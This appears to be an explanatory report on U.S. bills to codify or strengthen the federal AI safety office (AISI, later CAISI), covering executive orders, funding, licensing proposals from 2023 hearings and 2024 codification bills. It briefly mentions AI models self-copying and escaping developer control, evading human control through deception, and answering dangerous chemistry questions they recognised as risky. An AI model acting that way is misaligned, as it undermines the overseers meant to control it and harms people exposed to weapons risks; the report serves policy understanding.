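# Bills in Congress to Establish or Empower a Federal AI Safety Office

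## How the federal AI safety office came to exist without a law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small U.S. government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and writes guidance on their security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It exists by executive decision rather than by an act of Congress. Since 2023, members of Congress have written several bills to change this. Some would codify the office, or establish it in law. Others would create a stronger body with power to test, license or block AI models. As of December 6, 2026, none had become law.

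The office already has staff, a budget and testing agreements with leading developers, but an act of Congress could require the Commerce Department to keep it running and give it particular work. An act could also require companies to report to the office, submit models to it or obey its decisions. A bill can do either without the other, and the bills that simply codify the office would bind almost nobody outside the government.

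### Founding and renaming

The executive branch created the federal AI safety office and appointed its director without a vote in Congress. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it lasts until a president withdraws it. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for building AI systems safely and for red-teaming them, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Two days after the signing, the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a new institute at NIST to support those duties. The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments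 where researchers could study risks. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director in February 2024.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute remained in place. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into CAISI, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described its new work. The center would stay in NIST and continue to help industry write voluntary standards and test models under voluntary agreements. But it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess AI systems from rival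 countries for backdoors and foreign influence, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list omitted standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which had been prominent in 2023. A hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026) also says that the secretary restructured the institute and its responsibilities. He didn't need a vote in Congress because no statute had fixed the office's name or duties.

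The second renaming changed less than the first. President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In October, Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) described the order's effects at NASA. By the end of that month, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was calling the office "recently renamed". The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The codification bills of 2026 mostly use the older name, though one would have renamed the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials as the older name.

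The center's staff and publications have also depended on the executive branch. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

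Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. But NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. NIST has since issued draft guidance under the CAISSI name, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Whether a statute would have prevented any of this depends on its wording. The House Science Committee (2026) draft of a June 2026 codification bill uses the usual wording, that the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" a center on artificial intelligence in NIST within 60 days of enactment. "Shall" creates a legal duty that only another act of Congress could lift, which protects the center against abolition. So far, though, abolition has been the lesser danger. MeriTalk noted that the office survived a change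 of president and of party, with its name and mission altered. How well a bill protects the mission depends on how precisely it lists the center's duties, and a halt to publication becomes unlawful only if the bill requires publication. A sentence establishing a center does not by itself stop a president from dismissing its director.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress authorizes programs and funds them in separate laws. An authorization creates or continues a program and may cap its funding. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). A program can be authorized but receive no money, or receive money without an authorization of its own, as CAISI does.

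CAISI's money comes through the annual act that funds the Commerce and Justice Departments and the science agencies. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the direction for fiscal 2026: "no less than" $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for work through CAISI. The direction therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members petitioned the appropriators for the following year's budget, describes the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, which overstates what "up to" guarantees.

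The $10 million figure appears in an explanatory statement, where appropriators say how they want agencies to divide the act's funds. The act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a formal statement by House and Senate negotiators. Federal Budget IQ also describes limits on agencies' freedom to reorganize their activities or cut listed programs without the appropriations committees' approval. Congress has therefore acknowledged CAISI by name and put some restraint on the department, but only for a year at a time and without defining the center's powers.

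Transformer put the center's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which included part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, the center's nearest counterpart, had almost six times as much. ABC News, which left out the loan and counted only $10 million for the center, said eight times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The June 2026 bill would have authorized $20 million a year for the American center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill had been enacted, appropriators could still have provided less.

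### From voluntary standards to orders to stop

Bills on AI oversight differ most in what they let the government demand. From weakest to strongest, the powers run roughly as follows.

| Power | What the government can do | Where that leaves the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary standards | Publish guidance | Free to ignore it |
| Testing by agreement | Test models that a developer chooses to share | Free not to take part |
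| Mandatory reporting | Demand information about models, training and safeguards | Must answer, but may release the model |
| Compulsory access | Demand the model itself for testing | Must submit it, but may release it unless another rule forbids that |
| Licensing | Withhold approval | Must wait for approval before operating |
| Orders to stop | Suspend or restrict a particular model | May operate until the order comes |

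The order of the last two rows is debatable. A licensing rule covers every model in its scope in advance, and developers cannot proceed until the government agrees. An order to stop covers only one model and requires officials to notice a danger and act, but it can apply to a product already in wide use. Pre-deployment review, the examination of a model before its release, can accompany almost any of these powers, and its importance depends on whether the reviewer can refuse approval.

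CAISI works at the two weakest levels. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every leading developer. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026.

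Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, the office and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the test. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. FedScoop reported that models which recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Developers are not required to change anything in response to these results.

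The federal government once made reporting mandatory. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities, the security of their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds) and the results of their red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, an older law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The requirement ended when the order was revoked less than fifteen months later. Removing a reporting duty written into statute would have required a vote of Congress.

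The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, no federal law gave any agency broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. The executive branch has still acted. In 2026 the administration asked developers to voluntarily let it examine new models before release and, separately, made Anthropic suspend access to a model. Transformer found that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision to suspend access, although its staff had apparently tested the model days earlier.

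### The 10^26 threshold and preemption

Any compulsory rule has to say which models it covers. Most drafters want to cover frontier models, the most capable of their time, but not ordinary software. Many bills do this by setting a threshold for the total number of operations used to train a model, often 10^26, a figure that comes from Biden's order. An operation is a single calculation on whole numbers or on the computer's approximations of decimal numbers. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

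Computing power is a convenient but indirect measure of danger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The order defined the models of concern by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. The count of operations applied until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, evidently because a much smaller model of that kind could do serious harm. A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations and a dangerous model may fall below the line.

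Under the constitutional principle of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can go further and bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Congress could create an AI safety office without preempting state laws, but in practice the two are now negotiated together. Companies and many Republicans want one national rule in place of differing state ones, and a bill that strengthens federal oversight is an obvious place to put it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explained that a House draft of June 2026, for instance, combined codification of CAISI with a ban on state laws regulating the development of frontier models. A legislator who wants the office may therefore vote against such a bill to save a state's law.

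### How a bill becomes law, or doesn't

Sponsors sometimes first circulate a discussion draft, which is published for comment and has no formal standing. Once they introduce a bill, the House or Senate refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Bills about NIST usually go to the Science Committee in the House and the Commerce Committee in the Senate. The committee may hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it forward, but most bills never get one. Members may also leave difficult questions for later. For example, when the House Science Committee unanimously approved the June 2026 codification bill, the bill's sponsor offered an amendment to raise the center's funding and then withdrew it.

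The bill then goes to the full chamber. The House can pass it by a simple majority, but the Senate generally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so a contested bill needs support from both parties. The Senate can avoid this step for uncontroversial bills by passing them by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

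Small bills stall easily, so sponsors often try to attach them to legislation that Congress feels obliged to pass, most commonly the annual defense policy bill. Spending bills can also move fast once leaders have settled their contents. The act that included CAISI's fiscal 2026 money was introduced on January 6 and signed on January 23, according to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026). But the people managing the larger bill must agree to the addition, and a few well-placed opponents can block it. A 2024 codification bill, for example, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee but was left out of the defense bill after several Republican senators objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

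The last obstacle is time. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Its sponsors must then reintroduce it and send it through committee again, as the sponsors of the 2024 bill did in 2026. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

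## 2023: First proposals for a licensing body

On May 16, 2023, six months before the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, senators discussed creating a much stronger body that could stop a company from releasing a model. They did so at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was worried about the industry's direction.

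### The hearing of May 2023

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Altman's opening suggestion that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. His written testimony used the looser phrase "licensing or registration requirements" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and registration alone would amount to mandatory reporting.

Altman was more definite when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

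Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models would need a license. Altman said that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to apply, but that he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behavior or helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, rather than because of what the models of 2023 could do.

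Marcus wanted the government to act sooner. He proposed a safety review before any system reached about 100 million people, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also proposed an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, though some AI tools might need a license.

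The difference between OpenAI and IBM was not as crystal clear as Axios (2023) described it. IBM's Montgomery agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency, she said "absolutely".

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the sharpest doubts about an agency. He said that regulators usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested that Congress instead let people harmed by AI sue in federal court. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write any sweeping AI rules.

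### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Four months later, on September 8, 2023, Hawley and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, announced a plan that provided for both an agency and lawsuits, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The plan was a short outline for a future bill, not yet a discussion draft.

The text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal calls for an "independent oversight body". Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have to register with it, as would companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. The framework thus combined Altman's approach, which was based on a model's power, with IBM's, which was based on its use. It also went further than Altman had asked, since it would have covered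 GPT-4, which was already on the market.

To hold a license, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and incidents. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The body's staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators wanted to limit regulatory capture and the movement of officials between the regulator and the industry.

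The liability part followed Hawley's suggestion. Both the oversight body and private citizens could sue a company when its models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Congress would also make clear that AI companies could not use as a defense Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

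The framework left out much of what would determine the body's strength. It set no threshold for a "sophisticated" model, in computing power or any other measure. It made testing before release a condition of the license but specified no test or passing score, so a developer might have met the condition simply by having a testing program. It also did not specify whether the license covered the company or each model. A licensed company might release one model after another without further review, while a license for each model would require a review every time. The framework specified no fines, budget, deadlines or method of appointing the body's leaders, and it made no exception for small developers or for open models, whose weights anyone can download. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, supported considering a licensing agency but noted that someone would first have to define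 the key elements of such a system.

Even so, the framework had support from inside the industry. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who called it "a strong and positive step". The center, an advocacy group, urged Congress to require licenses for models like GPT-4.

Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley introduced no licensing bill that year. They did not introduce their bill on testing advanced models until 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that they proposed daily fines for developers who skipped a federal evaluation.

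### Two commissions for digital platforms

The regulators that senators wrote into bills in 2023 grew out of an earlier debate about social media. Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado had proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. LexBlog's *Sen. Bennet Introduces Digital Platform Commission Act* (2022) described a five-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and an 18-member "Code Council" that would propose standards to it. Bennet and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont reintroduced the bill two days after the Altman hearing, where Welch had said that Congress could never keep up with technology and absolutely needed an agency.

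They adapted it to AI mainly by changing definitions. The U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) defines an "algorithmic process" to include one that generates content, and a "digital platform" to include an online service that supplies its users with mostly machine-generated content. A popular chatbot would probably have qualified, but a developer that sold a model only to other businesses might not have, however powerful the model was.

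Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) listed the commission's powers as holding hearings, investigating, doing research, imposing fines and making rules. The bill included no licensing system. For platforms that the commission designated as "systemically important", the rules could require audits of algorithms, public assessments of the risk of spreading harmful content, and access for outside researchers. But the bill only required the commission to decide whether to make such rules, within 180 days of its third member's confirmation, and the commission could choose not to regulate whole classes of platform. To prevent conflicts of interest, commissioners and their close relatives could not own shares in companies that the commission significantly regulated, and the commission could not waive this ban for its own members.

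Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham included licenses in their *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, dated July 27, 2023. The bill would have amended the Clayton Act, one of the main antitrust laws, to create a commission for competition, privacy, transparency and national security online. The Milken Institute explained that an Office of Licensing would cover only "dominant" platforms, which the bill defined by annual sales and monthly American users. A one-page summary from Graham's office gave Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples.

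To keep its license, a platform would have to certify that it was following the rest of the act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*, the office could revoke the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had caused harm and that the company had done nothing to address. This is close to the opposite of what Altman and Marcus had described. The license depended on the size of the company, not the danger of its models, so a small laboratory with a very capable model would not have needed one. A company that did need a license would lose it only after a record of harm.

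Neither bill got a committee vote. The Senate referred Bennet's bill to the Commerce Committee. It referred the Warren-Graham bill to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *S.2597* (2023) lists no later action. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

### Lighter alternatives

In the House, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought Congress should learn more before it chose a regulator. In June 2023 he introduced the National AI Commission Act with Republican Ken Buck and Democrat Anna Eshoo. The bill would have set up a temporary commission of 20 experts, half chosen by each party, to review how the government already oversaw AI, recommend any new office it found necessary, and draft a set of rules graded by risk. The commission would have had no power over companies. The bill never left committee, and in February 2024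 House leaders instead set up a task force of members, with Lieu as co-chair.

In November 2023 Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed regulating AI without a new agency. Their AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act gave the work to the Commerce Department and sorted systems by use, much as IBM had recommended. Organizations using "high-impact" systems, which help decide matters such as housing, jobs or credit, would report to the department on how they had designed and tested them. The department would set testing standards for "critical-impact" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or criminal justice, and companies would certify their own compliance.

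Self-certification means that a company declares its own compliance and the government checks afterward, if at all. For a false declaration, the department could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. It could also have barred an organization that broke the rules on purpose from deploying a critical-impact system. But a general-purpose model would not have come under the stricter rules just because it was powerful. (Three bills of late 2026, including the MONITOR Act, would let the same department block models.) The Thune-Klobuchar bill advanced further than any of the commission bills. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

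### The arguments over licensing

The case for a license is that it works before anybody gets hurt. Marcus told Hawley that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and that existing law has no good way to deal with threats such as a foreign government producing false stories by the billion. Under the review Marcus favored, the developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. The government would not have to prove that the product was dangerous. Welch compared this to nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without a license.

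Hawley's worry about capture covers two problems. A regulator's staff may come to serve the companies they oversee, or the rules may keep competitors out. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned the U.S. Senate hearing that rules could achieve little for safety and still be so costly that "only the big players can do it". The conflict-of-interest clauses in the framework and in Bennet's bill address the first problem but not entry costs. On entry costs, Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He also said that having few leading developers made them easier to watch, which is probably true, but it also suits the incumbents.

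Open models make the same problem harder. Altman said he did not want rules to slow down open-source projects or individual researchers, who could not comply with rules that OpenAI could. He again proposed using the threshold, with lighter rules below it, but conceded in the same reply that a smaller model can still cause great harm. Above the threshold, a license does not suit an open model very well, because an agency can order a company to switch off its own service but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

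Marcus gave an example of how licensing could fall short for closed models too. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, outsiders built Auto-GPT, a free program that let the model use the internet and write code with little supervision. A review of the model alone could have missed these uses, so Marcus wanted checks both before and after release.

The strongest objection in 2023 was that nobody had agreed on what a safe model was. Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. According to Hendrix's transcript, Marcus explained part of the difficulty. If the test material was in a model's training data, a good score reveals little, and outsiders did not know what was in the data. AI had no equivalent of the clinical trials that drug regulators can rely on. Altman proposed testing for a few specific dangers rather than for "safety" in general. This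 makes the task manageable, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Hirono did not accept IBM's alternative either, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, and its maker cannot know in advance which use a customer has in mind.

Opponents of strict rules also warned of losing to China, and Altman listed that among the perils of an agency. Marcus replied that a country could let research run at full speed and still limit release, for example to one million or ten million people at first, so that problems would surface earlier. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and expertise of their own.

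### The Schumer forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to bring these proposals together outside the usual committees. With the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, where senators heard from company leaders, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for AI policy.

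The roadmap did not propose a licensing body or a new regulator. Its most concrete goal was at least $32 billion a year in funding for AI research outside defense. On the question that had divided the witnesses in May 2023, it asked committees to work out in what circumstances the government should require an evaluation of a model before release. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* observed that the group had left most of the bill-writing to the committees.

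This was a poor outcome for supporters of a licensing agency, who were spread across committees with different responsibilities. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came from a Judiciary subcommittee, the Warren-Graham bill was before the full Judiciary Committee, and Bennet's bill was before the Commerce Committee. No committee had a finished bill to license advanced models. The Commerce Committee also had the Thune-Klobuchar bill and jurisdiction over the new AI Safety Institute.

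## 2024: Bills to codify the AI Safety Institute

In 2024 the main effort in Congress moved from creating a new regulator to codifying the existing AI Safety Institute. Two bills would have done this. Senators Maria Cantwell (D-WA), who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young (R-IN) introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178) on April 18, with John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Ted Lieu (D-CA), who led the House task force on AI, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) on September 9.

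### What the bills would have created

The main provisions were as follows.

| | Senate bill, as the committee amended it | House bill, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Place | Inside NIST, under its director | Under NIST's director, who would run it or choose someone to do so |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days after enactment | None |
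| Money authorized for the office | No amount | $10 million, for fiscal 2025 only |
| Hiring of technical experts | Limit raised from 15 to 30, and power extended to the end of 2035 | Limit unchanged, and power extended from 2027 to 2029 |
| Testbeds | Joint program with the Energy Department, lasting seven years | None |
| Consortium of outside experts | Within 180 days, with consultation at least every quarter | Yes, but no deadline |
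| Expiry of the office | None | After six years |

The hiring provisions concern NIST's power to recruit a few specialists outside the slow, normal civil service process. This matters because the office competes with AI companies for staff.

In committee, senators shortened the Senate bill's list of tasks for the institute. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the April text and its replacement. In the April text, the institute's tasks included researching the safety of AI models, writing guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI had caused harm, and evaluating how foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) might affect the products built on them. The replacement omitted all three. The institute would still have assessed AI systems, supported red-teaming, published advice on protecting models from attack,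 written guidelines for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, checked whether existing tests of AI worked, and cooperated with similar bodies abroad.

The new text called for practices for "reliable and secure" development, where the April text had said "safe". In the section establishing the institute, the word "safety" now appeared only in the institute's name. The changes look like a concession to Republicans on the committee. The House bill's sponsors instead left "safety" out of their center's name but repeated it throughout the center's duties, usually at the end of a list that began with reliability and robustness.

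The most ambitious part of the Senate bill was its testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing of technology. NIST and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have some of the government's largest computers and long experience with nuclear secrets, would have looked first for security problems. The bill listed autonomous cyberattacks by AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some of the work could have taken place in classified facilities. But NIST would have had to pay the laboratories for their computing and expertise unless it obtained a waiver, and the bill authorized no money for that.

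The rest of the Senate bill had less to do with safety. It provided for public datasets, prize competitions, alliances with other countries on technical standards, and a study of federal rules that held back AI.

The House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), was much shorter and left more to the executive branch. It would have required NIST's director to establish the center, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The center's activities "may include" evaluating AI systems' capabilities and researching better ways to test them. Its firmer duties were to support research on AI risks, including those already demonstrable, and to assess how AI systems could endanger economic or national security. The director would have reported to Congress every year on the center's budget and goals. Staff, outside researchers and members of the public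 would have had a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity.

### Voluntary participation

Neither bill gave the office power to compel companies to do anything. The Senate version defined the institute's mission as helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". The institute could assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". The testing program would have given developers "the opportunity to voluntarily test foundation models", and the testbed section could not be read "to require a person to disclose any information". A separate clause ruled out any new enforcement authority for NIST's director.

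The House bill was even more explicit. Among other limits, it provided that nothing in it could be construed to "confer any regulatory authority" on any level of government or to "require any private sector entity to share data" with the center.

Neither bill would have given the institute new power over developers. It would have continued to publish guidance and test models by agreement, so a developer could have refused a test or released a model that had done badly on one. Neither bill included fines, because neither imposed requirements that a company could violate. For the same reason, neither needed a computing threshold or a definition of a frontier model.

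The Senate bill offered companies confidentiality in return for cooperating. Anything a company gave the institute and considered confidential would have been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Only the company and the institute could have seen it, though NIST's director could have released combined information that did not identify the companies. The company alone would have decided what was confidential, and the bill provided no way to challenge that decision.

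The House bill, as introduced, had no such exemption, but it would have barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that a company shared with NIST under the bill to regulate that company. Companies are more likely to hand over evidence of a problem if a regulator cannot use it against them. But the sponsors did not specify whether the center's own test results counted as information shared by the company. If the results did count, and the center found that a model could help someone build a weapon, a regulator might have been unable to act on the finding.

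Neither bill would have required the office to publish its assessments of models. The April version of the Senate bill mentioned public reports on tests of foundation models, where officials thought them appropriate, but the committee's final version did not. If either bill had become law, the administration could still legally have stopped publication in June 2026, as it did.

### The committee votes

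The Senate Commerce Committee considered S. 4178 on July 31, 2024, after postponing the markup several times. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, an industry source told Axios (2024). One, which no other senator supported, would have replaced the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on the AI rules in Biden's executive order and in the "AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles the White House published in 2022. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

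Cruz had more success with a smaller amendment. It would have required the president, within seven days of the bill's enactment, to bar federal agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas in their policies. Several were general statements about race and sex, such as that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". Others concerned AI, including recommendations that developers design AI to avoid disparate impacts (worse results for a protected group, even if unintended) or test for them before release. The institute would probably have violated the directive by advising companies to test hiring software for racial bias before release.

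MeriTalk reported that at least one of Cruz's amendments had passed, while Transformer reported that several had. The approved text also included rules on "temporary fellows", people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Fellows would have had to certify that they would not do work reserved for government officials, and inspectors general would have reported each year on who paid them. These provisions addressed a concern similar to one of Cruz's complaints, that AI companies were placing their people inside the government to write the rules.

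The committee approved the bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), so there is no record of who opposed it. At the same meeting, seven members voted against the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared access to computing and data, so Cruz was not the only member with doubts about a larger federal role in AI.

The House bill advanced more easily. The House Science Committee took it up on September 11, two days after Obernolte and Lieu introduced it, and approved an amended version by voice vote, according to The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, were both sponsors. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) listed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI among the bill's supporters.

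### For and against a law without enforcement

On October 21, 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups sent a letter asking the leaders of both parties in Congress to codify the institute before the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organized the letter. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and several groups that campaign for stricter controls on AI.

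ITI and ARI (2024) argued that a law and "the accompanying necessary resources" would settle NIST's role. They also argued that, with other countries setting up their own AI safety institutes, the United States could either lead the institutes' joint work or risk "letting other countries write the rules". The signatories wanted the U.S. institute to do "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", although neither bill specifically required tests before release.

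Companies had reason to sign the letter because the bills imposed no requirements on them and gave them a say in voluntary standards through the consortium. Groups that wanted much stricter regulation signed too. One was the Center for AI Policy, which supported the House bill and had urged Congress in 2023 to license models like GPT-4. For such groups, a permanent office with technical staff was worth having even before it had any power, since a future regulator would need people who knew how to test a model.

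A more urgent reason to codify the institute was that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order. MeriTalk noted that the institute's survival was in some doubt without an act of Congress. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who joined the Senate bill in the autumn, told NOTUS in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that not every agency could afford to hire its own AI experts, but all of them could use experts at NIST.

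Later events partly support this case. The institute outlived the order, so the fear that it would be abolished was exaggerated. But under the Senate bill, the Commerce Secretary would have needed an act of Congress to rename the institute in 2025. The Secretary also could not simply have dropped the work on authenticating AI-generated content, because the bill listed it among the institute's functions. The House bill would have protected the mission less, because many of the center's activities were optional.

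The complaint that the bills were too weak was partly about money. The institute was running on $10 million that Congress had provided in March 2024. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS that without more money a bill was "just noise". NOTUS reported that neither bill included dedicated funding. The House bill did authorize $10 million, but that would only have matched what the institute already had. In a budget estimate for the House bill, CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) gave the same figure. (CBO is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost.)

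The institute also lacked power. It could test only what companies chose to share, so it would learn little from those that wanted to hide problems. Some senators wanted a stronger office, and in 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote a separate bill to create one.

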